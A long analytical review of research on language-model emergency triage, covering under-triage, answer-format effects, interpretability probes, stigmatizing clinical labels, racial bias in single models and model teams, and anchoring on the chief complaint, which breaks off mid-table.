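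Two urgency levels were acceptable in every borderline case, so most of the shifts weren't errors by the study's own standard. Only 3 of the 480 borderline replies were less urgent than both. The shifts could still be harmful, because in 24 of the 30 borderline vignettes the acceptable answers were C and D. A relative's opinion could therefore decide whether somebody with a suspected blood clot went to hospital that night or saw a doctor two days later.

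In clear cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a remark playing down the symptoms had no significant effect. Among patients who needed care within 48 hours or sooner, the under-triage rate was 17.9% without the remark and 13.4% with it, so if anything the remark went with less under-triage. They suggest that a remark has little influence when the clinical signals are strong. This is plausible, but a later test on another model found a clear emergency in which such a remark had a large effect.

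### Race, gender, barriers to care and crisis messages

None of the other three changes had a significant effect, but this is only weak evidence of fairness. In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, ChatGPT Health under-triaged patients in 19 of 112 replies when the message described them as Black, compared with 16 of 112 for the rest. The odds ratio is 1.96, with an interval from 0.51 to 7.53, so the odds of under-triage for Black patients could be anywhere from about half to more than seven times those for the rest. The researchers do not interpret this result as showing equity. The figures for women and men are identical. For barriers to care, the interval in clear cases runs from 0.13 to 1.95.

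The test also showed a problem with suicide safeguards. ChatGPT Health can display a banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. In the seven scenarios that involved suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 replies, and those 41 came from 4 of the 14 vignettes.

In one of those scenarios, the patient has suicidal thoughts and a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 replies when the vignette gave only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. Normal blood tests don't make a suicidal patient safer, so this is one of the clearest examples in the field of irrelevant information changing the result. In another scenario, the banner appeared more often with the measurements (16 of 16 replies) than without them (7 of 16).

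*Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, quotes senior author Girish Nadkarni as calling the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts hardly support an inversion. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 replies (17%) when the patient had a method in mind and in 25 of 128 (20%) when the patient did not. Each rate depends on one or two vignettes that triggered the banner nearly every time. The alerts are better described as erratic, which is still a serious fault in a safeguard of this kind. Most of these replies date from more than two weeks after the main test, so OpenAI may have changed the system in between.

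### The dispute over the answer format

OpenAI welcomed independent research but said that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse, a magazine for British doctors. eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* reports the more specific objection that OpenAI intends the tool for continuing conversations with follow-up questions, while the test allowed one prompt and one reply.

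A peer reviewer raised much the same point before publication and suggested letting the service answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the single-letter answer because it gives reproducible scores without later interpretation, but they listed it as a limitation. They did not test other prompts. They also argued that their tidy, complete vignettes were a best case, so real patients' messages would probably produce at least as many errors.

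Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the answer format in two studies, reported in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. An earlier version of the paper included only the first study and attributed the failures to the format, "not model capability". They narrowed that claim because of the second study's results. They used general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region.

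The first study used 17 new scenarios, which LLMs wrote under a physician's direction. Five models answered them in the original exam-like format and as ordinary patient messages with no restrictions on the reply. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam-like format and 70.1% with patient messages. The format made a much larger difference for three of the models on one asthma case, which each model answered 25 times in each format with the same clinical content. When they had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended it every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats.

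This result favours the critics, but the comparison across all 17 scenarios was flawed because it changed several things at once and didn't use the original scenarios. The new ketoacidosis patient, for example, had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing rapidly, so the models' perfect score on that case doesn't show that they would recognise the earlier, subtler stage in the original.

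The second study fixed both problems. The researchers gave six models the 60 original vignettes in their baseline form, using four formats that kept the clinical facts the same. A physician who had not seen any replies checked the patient-style rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight of the 60 because the rewriting had changed their content or urgency. Two LLM judges converted free-text replies into letters.

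| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, 4 emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original format, including a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time free text did worse. On the four emergency vignettes, the same patient-style messages led to under-triage in 50% of free-text answers and 21% of letter answers. However, the judges gave a C to every free-text answer that counted as under-triage, often for advice such as "be seen today". The scale has no level for "today", so same-day advice falls in the same category as a visit in two days' time.

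Many free-text replies were also conditional. For the ketoacidosis patient without laboratory results, the models typically identified the likely diagnosis, told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, and advised going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. As instructed, the judges scored the main recommendation and ignored the conditions. By a keyword count, 60% of all free-text replies made escalation depend on missing information, and 37% asked the patient a question. Such a reply might serve a patient with a ketone meter well. But its value depends on what the patient does next and whether the model uses the patient's answer, and models have difficulty combining evidence across a conversation.

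The format effect also differed by model. Switching from the original prompt to patient-style messages with free-text answers lowered accuracy by 9.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.5 points for GPT-5.3 Instant, but changed it by less than one point for GPT-5.4 and both Gemini models. In a separate single-run trial, Fraile Navarro and colleagues added a long instruction to reason like an experienced clinician and keep seriousness apart from urgency. GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy rose to 90.0%, from 74.2% on the same messages in free text, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 66.7%.

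The critics are right that 52% isn't a stable property of LLMs. Their results also weaken the argument that the original test was a best case, because patient-style wording raised accuracy slightly when the model still had to answer with a letter. However, the rewrites kept every fact, including the laboratory values, and real patients leave facts out.

Their comparison of the 17% with ChatGPT Health's own record on the baseline vignettes, where it under-triaged one of four, is weaker. That record rests on one reply per vignette, and the reply about the asthma patient without measurements was atypical. ChatGPT Health under-triaged that patient in 15 of 16 conditions, and the baseline was the only exception. The six general models under-triaged the same patient in 8 of 12 replies to the original prompt, so the failure on this vignette carries over to other models.

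Whether it is a failure is disputed. The physician who checked the critics' results didn't agree that the asthma patient needed an emergency department immediately. One physician's view doesn't outweigh those of the original three, who agreed closely. But the version without measurements kept D as the answer even though it lacked the oxygen level and lung function readings that best supported D, so the objection has some merit for that version.

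Both studies are also limited in what they can attribute to format, because each format produced a new reply. A lower score could mean worse advice, or similar advice that fits the scale badly. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why their revised title includes "not only".

### The one retest of the remark

The second study used only baseline vignettes, which contain no minimising remark, so it provides evidence about the overall failure rate but not about the remark's effect.

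In a small retest, the researchers in the first study ran the original asthma and ketoacidosis prompts without measurements on two models, under all 16 conditions. Half of the conditions contained the remark.

| Model | Case | Emergency care recommended, no remark | Emergency care recommended, with remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Asthma | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Ketoacidosis | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
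| Claude Opus 4.6 | Asthma | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Ketoacidosis | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The last row is the most alarming result so far on minimising remarks. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the emergency every time without the remark, but under-triaged it in seven of eight replies when the patient passed on a reassuring opinion. If the remark had no effect, a split this uneven would occur about once in 700 tries. The case was also a clear emergency, and the original study found no effect in cases of that kind. ChatGPT Health itself sent this same patient to the emergency department under all 16 conditions.

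This result comes from one vignette and one model. The eight versions differ only in race, gender and barriers to care, so they amount to one case run eight times. The asthma difference is small enough to be due to chance. The retest also used the forced-letter format, so we can't tell whether Claude Opus 4.6, answering in its own words, would have dropped the emergency advice or made it conditional. Developers have since replaced both models, as well as the model that ChatGPT Health used in January.

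### Reading urgency inside open models

If a model picks the wrong letter, it may have misjudged the case, or it may have registered the danger and lost it on the way to the answer. With open models, whose internal calculations anyone can inspect, researchers can look for the point at which the information fades. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, did this with the same 60 vignettes and three small models: Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B. Their main tool was a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some fact about a text from a model's internal activity while it processes that text. The procedure went as follows:

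1. The model processes a patient-style vignette. For each token (a word or part of a word), every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers.
2. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, converts the numbers from one late layer into thousands of features, which are patterns that tend to respond to particular kinds of content.
3. The researchers record each feature's strongest response anywhere in the vignette.
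4. They train the probe to predict from these responses whether emergency care is among the acceptable answers, as it is for 28 of the 60 vignettes.
5. They train it on 59 vignettes, test it on the one left out, and repeat this until every vignette has had its turn.
6. They do the same with the features at the decision token, the last token before the model starts its answer.

The metric is ROC-AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen emergency vignette higher than a randomly chosen non-emergency one. A perfect probe gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. There are 28 × 32 = 896 such pairs here, so a ROC-AUC of 0.954 means the probe put about 41 of them in the wrong order.

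| Model | Vignette, letter / free text | Decision token, letter / free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 / 0.962 | 0.871 / 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.836 / 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.525 / 0.485 |

Emergency status is easy to read from the vignette and harder to read at the decision token, although the drop for Gemma 3 4B isn't statistically significant. In the letter format, the features the researchers had identified as medical did not activate at that token in any of the 60 cases. In the two Gemma models, features that peak on the answer instructions made up more than 91% of the measured direct influence on the choice of letter. The researchers conclude that the format probably has its effect when the model selects an answer, after it has processed the case.

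The table supports that conclusion less well than it seems to. These models process text from left to right and the answer instructions come last, so the activity over the vignette, shown in the first column, has to be almost the same in both formats. The drop at the decision token is also about as large in free text as with a letter, so it can't alone explain why the two formats give different answers.

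The near-perfect scores also call for caution. Each scenario appears twice among the 60 vignettes, with and without measurements, and both versions have the same reference answer. When the researchers left one vignette out, the other version stayed in the training set. A probe could therefore score well by recognising the scenario, without finding a general representation of urgency in the model's activity.

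Even a perfectly accurate probe wouldn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. A probe could very likely detect the patient's sex from the same activity, though it may have no effect on the answer. Researchers supply the labels and train the probe to find any pattern that matches them, whether or not the model's later layers respond to that pattern. To show that the model uses the pattern, they have to alter it and see the answer change. When Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues altered features linked to the answer format in Gemma 3 4B, at most 2 of the 60 answers changed.

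A probe's failure to detect information doesn't prove that the information is absent either. For Qwen3-8B, the probe at the decision token did no better than chance, yet the model chose an acceptable letter in 75% of cases. The information must have reached the answer by a route the probe missed, perhaps through other layers or through activity that the autoencoder reproduced poorly.

A simpler test in the same study explains some of the format effect without examining the models' internals. Free text raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy by about 17 points and lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 10. Qwen3-8B lost about 7 points, which could be chance. Gemma 3 4B kept choosing B when C was correct. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which recommendation, its accuracy rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to the 71.7% it achieved in free text. Its errors were therefore largely due to how the original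 answer key paired letters with recommendations.

### The 53-point gap and four attempts to close it

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to use such internal information to correct triage errors. They asked the open model Qwen 2.5 7B to assess each of 400 patient messages in free text. It flagged 65 of the 144 messages that contained a clinical hazard, or 45.1%. A probe on its internal activity separated hazardous from harmless messages with a ROC-AUC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues subtract the 45.1% from the 98.2% and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's internal information and its answers.

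The subtraction mixes two measures. The 45.1% is the share of hazards the model caught, while ROC-AUC also depends on how the model handles harmless messages. The model correctly treated 84.4% of those as harmless, and a ROC-AUC calculated from its yes-or-no answers would be about 65%, which leaves a gap of 33 points. The scoring program also missed some correct answers because it searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and overlooked advice addressed to a care coordinator, such as contacting the patient's provider. With a better search, the model's detection rate rose to 72.9%, and the gap as the researchers calculated it fell to 25 points.

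The probe's score is probably too high as well. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, while real patients wrote 188 of the 256 harmless ones. Doctors and patients write differently, so a probe could use writing style as a surface cue. One that detected only who wrote the message would reach a ROC-AUC of about 83% here.

The attempts at correction don't depend on the exact size of the gap. Basu and colleagues tried four ways of changing a model's internal activity while it answered:

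- Steerling-8B is a model that passes its calculations through 33,732 named medical concepts. The researchers changed the values of those most closely linked to each hazard.
- In Qwen, they used a sparse autoencoder to find features associated with hazards and fixed the top 20 at the levels typical of hazards the model had caught.
- They computed the average difference in Qwen's activity between caught and missed hazards at one layer, and added it at the last token. This is their version of activation patching.
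- They added a similar difference, taken from the layer where the probe worked best, throughout the answer. They call this a truthfulness separator vector.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Medical concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts, for comparison (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
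| Activation patching, strongest setting (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strongest setting (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the relevant concepts did no better than changing random ones, and both did more harm than good. Neither fixing the hazard features nor fixing random features changed any decisions. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the change, but the lack of any effect could also mean the intervention was too weak to be a fair test.

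The last two methods helped at high strength, but they left at least three-quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected. At normal strength they caused as many misses as they corrected. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could compare the separator vector's best result with a random change of equal strength, although at half that strength the vector clearly beat a random change. The counts leave out harmless messages, so a method that made the model more likely to flag any message would look good in this table.

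Basu and colleagues also suggest using the probe only to flag cases for a person to check, without changing the model's answer. This avoids the problem of steering, but it depends on the probe detecting danger in real patient messages. Their set contained only 12 real messages with a hazard.

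## Stigmatizing labels and other descriptions of the patient

A triage record also contains what other people have written about the patient. A nurse may note that he has come in 17 times this year, that he has a psychiatric history, or that he "insists" he is in pain. Some of these remarks are useful medical history, some are the writer's opinion, and many are both. In the largest outcome-based test of their effect on LLM triage, from October 2026, some labels led models to pass over patients who were about to get worse. Race, language and insurance had no consistent effect of this kind, although several other studies have found that race changes LLM triage.

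### Frequent visits and psychiatric history

Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center ran the October test, and UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes the design. They took emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and paired patients who looked about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. Three open models then chose which patient in each pair should get priority. When the patient summaries contained only neutral clinical information, all three models did much better than chance at picking the patient who later deteriorated.

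The researchers then added one detail to the summary of the patient who was about to get worse and asked again. A harmful flip means that the model switched to preferring the patient who stayed stable. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports the results of 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of added detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor caused harmful flips in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A psychiatric history caused them in up to 9.5%. Both percentages are the worst results rather than typical ones.

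Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shifts. This result also serves as a control, because if any extra sentence could cause such shifts, a line about insurance should have done about as much harm as a line about psychiatric emergencies.

The results varied a lot between models, and choosing between two patients is simpler than ordering a full waiting room. The count of harmful flips also leaves out cases where a label leads the model to the right choice. If the stable patient is the frequent visitor, a model that gives frequent visitors lower priority will choose correctly more often, so the effect on overall accuracy depends on which patients carry the labels. Such a model still disadvantages a frequent visitor who is deteriorating.

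### Why later deterioration is a better yardstick

Most triage studies score a model against the level that a nurse or physician assigned at the time. This is a poor way to measure the effect of a stigmatizing label on the model, because the same label may have influenced that person.

Suppose a man arrives with abdominal pain on his seventeenth visit of the year. The nurse, who has seen him many times, puts him at ESI level 4. By evening he is in intensive care with a perforated bowel. If models are scored against the nurse's label, one that also chose level 4 is counted as correct and one that chose level 2 is counted as over-triaging, even though his outcome shows that level 2 was much closer to right.

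The triage levels that nurses assign are therefore least reliable in the cases where stigma does harm. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, use these levels to score accuracy but warn that the levels are prone to mistakes. In the large Californian study of human triage, the assigned levels missed about a third of critically ill patients.

Deterioration is also an imperfect measure of urgency. A patient whom staff treat quickly may stay stable because of the treatment, so the "stable" member of a pair could have been the more urgent one on arrival. Jarrett and colleagues' design limits this problem because each patient's outcome is the same with and without the added label. A noisy outcome therefore can't cause the model to change its choice. It can only make some flips look harmful when they weren't, or the reverse.

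### The wording pairs also change the facts

Jarrett and colleagues also compared neutral and stigmatizing versions of the same detail. The stigmatizing version did more harm in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. That would be strong evidence that wording alone matters if the versions differed only in wording, but the two examples that UT Southwestern gives don't:

- "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" and "17 visits in the past 12 months"
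- "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today"

In the heroin example, one patient is taking prescribed treatment and the other injected a street drug that day. A clinician would want to know this, since injecting can cause serious infections and recent use can explain drowsiness. But the difference doesn't obviously justify the extra flips, which were toward lower urgency. If anything, injecting heroin that day is a reason to see the patient sooner. Stigma is a plausible explanation, but so is a clinical mistake, such as blaming a fast heart rate on drugs when the cause is an infection.

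The example about visits has a different flaw. The neutral phrase, "multiple chronic conditions", suggests a medically fragile patient, while a visit count doesn't. Part of the gap could arise because the neutral phrase raises the patient's priority, even if the visit count doesn't lower it. The range of 1.4 to 7.1 points therefore combines the effects of different wording and different facts in unknown proportions. A cleaner minimal pair would include "17 visits in the past 12 months" in both versions and add "frequent flyer" to one.

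### Doubt, blame and maligning language in clinical notes

*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026), a Johns Hopkins University study, controls the wording more tightly, though it covers treatment rather than triage. The researchers had clinical experts write one neutral case for each of four conditions that attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then prepared 21 stigmatizing substitutions for each case. Seven cast doubt on the patient's account, seven blamed the patient, and seven described the patient in demeaning terms. Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same.

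Most of the published examples are closer to true minimal pairs than the heroin example, but some still change the content:

| Type | Neutral version | Stigmatizing version | Change in content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | None |
| Doubt | Discomfort limits the movement test | "poor effort" in the movement test | A different reason for the poor result |
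| Blame | Trouble reaching the pharmacy means missed doses | "intermittently noncompliant", with "trouble" in quotation marks | Very little |
| Blame | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | "Sometimes" becomes "frequently" |
| Maligning | 8–10 pain crises a year, typically needing opioids | "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" | The reason for the visits disappears |

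Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among four treatment options for each case. The least intensive option scored 0, the middle two scored 50 each, and the most intensive scored 100. For sickle cell pain, the options ranged from ketorolac, a non-opioid, to 4 mg of hydromorphone, a strong opioid.

All nine models tended towards less intensive treatment when the notes contained stigmatizing language. A single stigmatizing sentence caused a statistically significant change, and more sentences made it larger. Language expressing doubt reduced treatment intensity most, and the drop was largest for fibromyalgia. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because fibromyalgia has no objective test, so the record contains little to counter a doubting tone. The effect of stigmatizing language was largest in Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 and smallest in GLM-5.0.

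A lower score doesn't always mean worse care, because the scale gives full marks to a hydromorphone dose four times as large as the next option, and a cautious doctor might well prefer the smaller one. The study also uses only four cases. Each ran in 128 versions with different names, ages and other personal details, but these versions are not independent patients, so the significance tests overstate the certainty. The agreement between nine models from different developers is more persuasive than any of the p-values.

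The models also completed a questionnaire for clinicians, which asks how much they like the patient and how likely the patient is to exaggerate or misuse drugs. Their answers became more negative in every condition. These answers can't establish Huang and colleagues' inference that stigmatizing language damages the model's underlying representation of the patient. If a note says that a patient overuses oxycodone, a model that rates drug misuse as likely may only be repeating the note.

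The researchers tried two corrections on the model with the largest drop in each condition. Having the model reason at length before answering reduced the effect but didn't remove it, and in the cirrhosis case it barely helped when the note contained many stigmatizing sentences. Asking the model to rewrite the note in neutral language first worked less well than the extra reasoning.

A model can only rewrite the stigmatizing phrases it detects, and models vary in how well they detect them. George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased* (2026) reports that the largest model in another study identified 94% of stigmatizing text but only 47% of text that wasn't stigmatizing. The smallest model identified only 2% of the stigmatizing text but 99.7% of the rest. Adding an example to the prompt improved every model. Training helped far more in *Detecting stigmatizing language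 in clinical notes with large language models*, where a small Llama 3 model reached 97.2% accuracy after training on labelled intensive care notes. A specialised filter might therefore work where self-rewriting failed, but neither detection study tested whether filtering improves later decisions.

### Favourable and unfavourable descriptions

Stigma is only one way background information can change a triage level. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, the gpt-4o-mini study from January 2026, covers 32 topics, including insurance, living arrangements, missed appointments and time in jail. Each topic has a favourable and an unfavourable sentence. For earlier hospital use, the favourable patient has had no emergency visits in a year and the unfavourable one has had several in six months. The public part of the test used 220 visits to Beth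 Israel Deaconess.

For three-quarters of the topics, the favourable and unfavourable versions produced significantly different average ESI levels. The study reports that gpt-4o-mini commonly rated the patient as more urgent when the sentence was unfavourable and less urgent when it was favourable. The harmful flips in Jarrett and colleagues' test were in the opposite direction, because unfavourable labels lowered patients' priority.

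For some other topics, both versions moved the level in the same direction. The study concludes that gpt-4o-mini reacts to certain words without understanding them. A simpler explanation is that any sentence added at the start of the prompt, where the template puts it, has some effect. Testing an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the weather, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

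The topics were meant to have no bearing on ESI, but several do. One unfavourable patient left hospital within the past two weeks, another fears a violent partner, and a third lives over an hour away and faced long delays. A nurse could reasonably ask more questions about all three, so the estimate that three-quarters of the topics worked as pure surface cues is too high.

The most useful finding is that gpt-4o-mini treated ambulance arrival as a sign of severity, and that White patients at this hospital were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients at the same acuity level. A system that follows this shortcut could favour White patients even if race is deleted from the prompt.

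### Race, sex, housing and sexual orientation

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of race and sex. They made 12 versions of each of about 190 visits, combining two sexes with six racial categories, and asked seven models to assign each version an ESI level. The ESI has no separate rules for race or sex, so they counted any systematic difference as bias, though they acknowledged that sex in particular can matter clinically.

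GPT-4o-mini had the largest gap. It gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and White men 3.05, which is two-thirds of a level less urgent. Black men averaged 2.58. The study's text describes bias in every model, with White men consistently last, but its detailed results show no significant differences for Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, and White men were last, or tied for last, in only three of the seven models.

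When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to reason before answering, the gap between its most and least favoured groups shrank from 0.66 to 0.23 levels. The same technique brought little or no improvement in triage accuracy, but it may still be worth using for fairness.

These gaps are the reverse of what one would expect from human triage. According to *Uncovering Latent Bias*, nurses in the large Californian study were 41% more likely to under-triage Black men than White women. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers' safety training may have produced the models' preferences, but they didn't test this.

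In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) covered a wider range of descriptions. They gave nine models 500 invented emergency cases, each in a plain version and 23 versions that named a group, such as Black, unhoused, transgender or high-income. The models answered four questions about each version, for a total of 432,000 answers.

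The effect on triage was small. For groups including Black, unhoused and transgender patients, the models rated fewer than two more cases per hundred as "urgent" than they did for the patient with no description. The effect on mental health referrals was far larger. GPT-4o recommended an assessment 73% more often for unhoused patients. The headline finding that models send marginalised groups for urgent care more often is correct, but most of the evidence for large effects concerns referrals.

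In one example, a 45-year-old has back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment when the case described the patient as gay, bisexual, transgender or heterosexual, but not in the plain version. "Heterosexual" had this effect in four of the five published examples. Two physicians who reviewed such cases saw no clinical reason for an assessment. The cue in these cases seems to have been the mention of sexual orientation itself, much as some topics moved gpt-4o-mini in the same direction whether the sentence was favourable or not.

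The final version of the study was larger. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that it used 1,000 cases with 32 patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million answers, and that high-income patients more often got recommendations for CT or MRI scans. UCSF's summary, *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, adds that prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

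In the 2024 version, the researchers confronted GPT-4o about 40 mental health recommendations that it had made only after they added a description of the patient. GPT-4o had openly cited the patient's background in 30 of them, and it withdrew 20 of those (67%). It withdrew only 4 of the other 10, where the background's influence was hidden. Someone has to suspect a recommendation before they can challenge it, and that is hardest when the model doesn't mention the patient's background.

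### A race word in front of a team of models

Some developers now have several models discuss a case before a final step produces an answer, expecting discussion to remove individual errors. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether it also removes the effect of race. They took 120 real emergency cases and changed only the word for the patient's race. Five copies of one model rated each case independently, then discussed it for two rounds, and a final step combined their decisions. They repeated this with five model families and four discussion arrangements: every copy reads every other, a ring, a chain, and a central hub.

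The table shows how often the independent ratings differed between the Black and White versions, out of 1,440 pairs per model. It also shows the average gap in ESI levels across the four arrangements. A negative gap means more urgent triage for the Black version.

| Model | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Gap before discussion | Gap in the team's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
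| Qwen3 | 80 | 25 | −0.033 to −0.044 | −0.031 to −0.064 |
| Mistral | 127 | 26 | −0.022 to −0.086 | −0.019 to −0.069 |
| MedGemma | 93 | 24 | −0.033 to −0.064 | −0.039 to −0.058 |
| Phi-4 | 63 | 26 | −0.014 to −0.031 | −0.025 to −0.042 |
| Llama | 99 | 11 | −0.047 to −0.061 | −0.039 to −0.061 |

Some of these flips are random variation, which should go about equally in both directions. For Qwen3, 80 of the 1,440 pairs flipped in one direction and 25 in the other, a difference of 55. Race therefore accounts for a net shift in about 4% of ratings, compared with a total flip rate of 7.3%. A gap of −0.05 is equivalent to moving one patient in twenty up a level.

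The gap is small but persistent, and discussion didn't remove it. The team's decision favoured the Black version in all 20 combinations of model and arrangement. Across the 60 runs behind these averages, the gap was negative in 57 and zero in three. All the runs used the same 120 cases, so they aren't independent tests, but chance is unlikely to explain such agreement across five model families.

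Wang and colleagues also report that every model has at least one arrangement that amplifies the gap, but this claim is much weaker. For Qwen3 with everyone reading everyone, the gap grew from −0.044 to −0.047, a change of about one rating in 360. The gap also varies between arrangements before discussion, when the arrangement can't matter because the models haven't yet read each other's answers. For Mistral, this initial gap ranges from −0.022 to −0.086 by chance, a larger difference than most of the changes that the study attributes to discussion.

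One case shows how a team can settle on the biased answer. Three of the five models independently rated the Black version one level more urgent than the White version, while the other two rated both versions the same. After one round of discussion, those two had adopted the majority's rating. Each team saw only one version of the patient, so the models couldn't learn from the discussion that the other version was rated differently.

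Reading the models' explanations wouldn't have revealed it either. In a rerun with Qwen3 and Mistral, the team's level differed between the two versions in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race. Some of the 62 differences must be random, and in those there would have been no racial reason to mention.

Wang and colleagues tried to correct the final step by instructing it to be fair, or by removing race words from its input. Neither changed any gap by more than about 0.02. The models had already produced their ratings by then, and the difference in those ratings carried through to the result. Asking each model to correct its own bias from the start widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. The researchers attribute this to a bias in how the team combines its members' answers, but their data show the gap before any discussion. Another possible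 explanation, which they didn't test, is that the instruction draws attention to race.

Their preferred remedy gives each of the five models a different demographic version of the same patient. When every model could read all the others, the gap between the models that saw the Black and White versions shrank by 67% to 94%. In the chain, where no model sees all the views, the gap grew in three of the five model families. A simpler option is to leave race out of every model's input, which makes the gap zero by design. Average error then changed by no more than 0.04 of a level. Leaving race out wouldn't deal with indirect signs of it, such as ambulance arrival, but the experiments covered only explicit words, so they can't show that giving the models different versions would work better.

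### Why the findings on race differ

Jarrett and colleagues found no consistent harm from race, while Wang and colleagues found an effect in every team, but both results can be right. Jarrett and colleagues count a flip as harmful when it takes priority away from the patient who will deteriorate. In Wang and colleagues' test, the word "Black" tended to make a patient more urgent. Adding it to the deteriorating patient's summary would then lead the model to keep the right choice or switch to it, and neither counts as harm. Other patients in the queue would lose priority, but this measure leaves them out.

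Either of the two tasks could also miss an effect that the other detects. A small change in how urgent a patient seems will alter an ESI level only if the case was already near a boundary between levels, and it will alter a choice between two patients only if they already seemed about equally urgent.

The choice of model also matters, because Lee and colleagues found large gaps in GPT-4o-mini and none in o3-mini. Differences between hospitals are a less likely explanation, because Beth Israel Deaconess supplied the cases for Lee's and Wang's studies and for part of Jarrett's test. The null result for race in the ChatGPT Health test adds little because its interval was so wide.

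Other work on framing supports Jarrett's pattern. Huang and colleagues found that stigmatizing language affected treatment far more than name, age, gender or race did. In *AI-assisted rheumatology triage changes with referral framing*, Omar, Naffaa and colleagues tested five models on 30 cases. The largest shifts came from how the notes framed the case, although the researchers had expected demographic details to matter most. Describing a patient as anxious raised the share of answers that blamed psychological causes from 4.5% to 13.1%, and a dismissive remark from the referring clinician lowered urgency. Race, socioeconomic status and language barriers had no detectable effect, but a test with 30 cases could easily miss a shift as small as one patient in twenty.

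## Reliance on the first complaint in a triage conversation

Tests of labels and framing give a model a finished description of the patient, but at a real triage desk the nurse has to gather that description by asking questions. A man says he has had heartburn since lunch, and it takes the nurse several questions to find out that the pain reaches his jaw and that he is sweating. Heartburn is his chief complaint, the first reason a patient gives for the visit. The chief complaint is usually good evidence of severity, but two patients with the same illness can start with different symptoms. A triage system that settled on an urgency level after hearing only "heartburn" would put this man too far down the queue.

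*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current models anchor on the patient's first complaint, meaning that they give it too much weight in later judgments. The paper has strong evidence that models triage badly from simulated conversations, but much weaker evidence that anchoring is the reason.

### Five points in one conversation

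The researchers used 425 simulated nurse-patient conversations, each with a known ESI level, and 50 that two emergency clinicians wrote (some of the paper's figures give 40). A simulated conversation has about 20 utterances. At each of five checkpoints, six models received the ESI rules and the transcript so far and returned a level. The first checkpoint comes after four utterances, which cover the chief complaint, and the others come after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining utterances. For comparison, the models also rated the 425 cases from structured records that list the complaint, symptoms, vital signs and other fields.

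The table gives each model's QWK against the known levels.

| Model | Structured record | Simulated, first 4 turns | Simulated, all turns | Clinician-written, first 4 turns | Clinician-written, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
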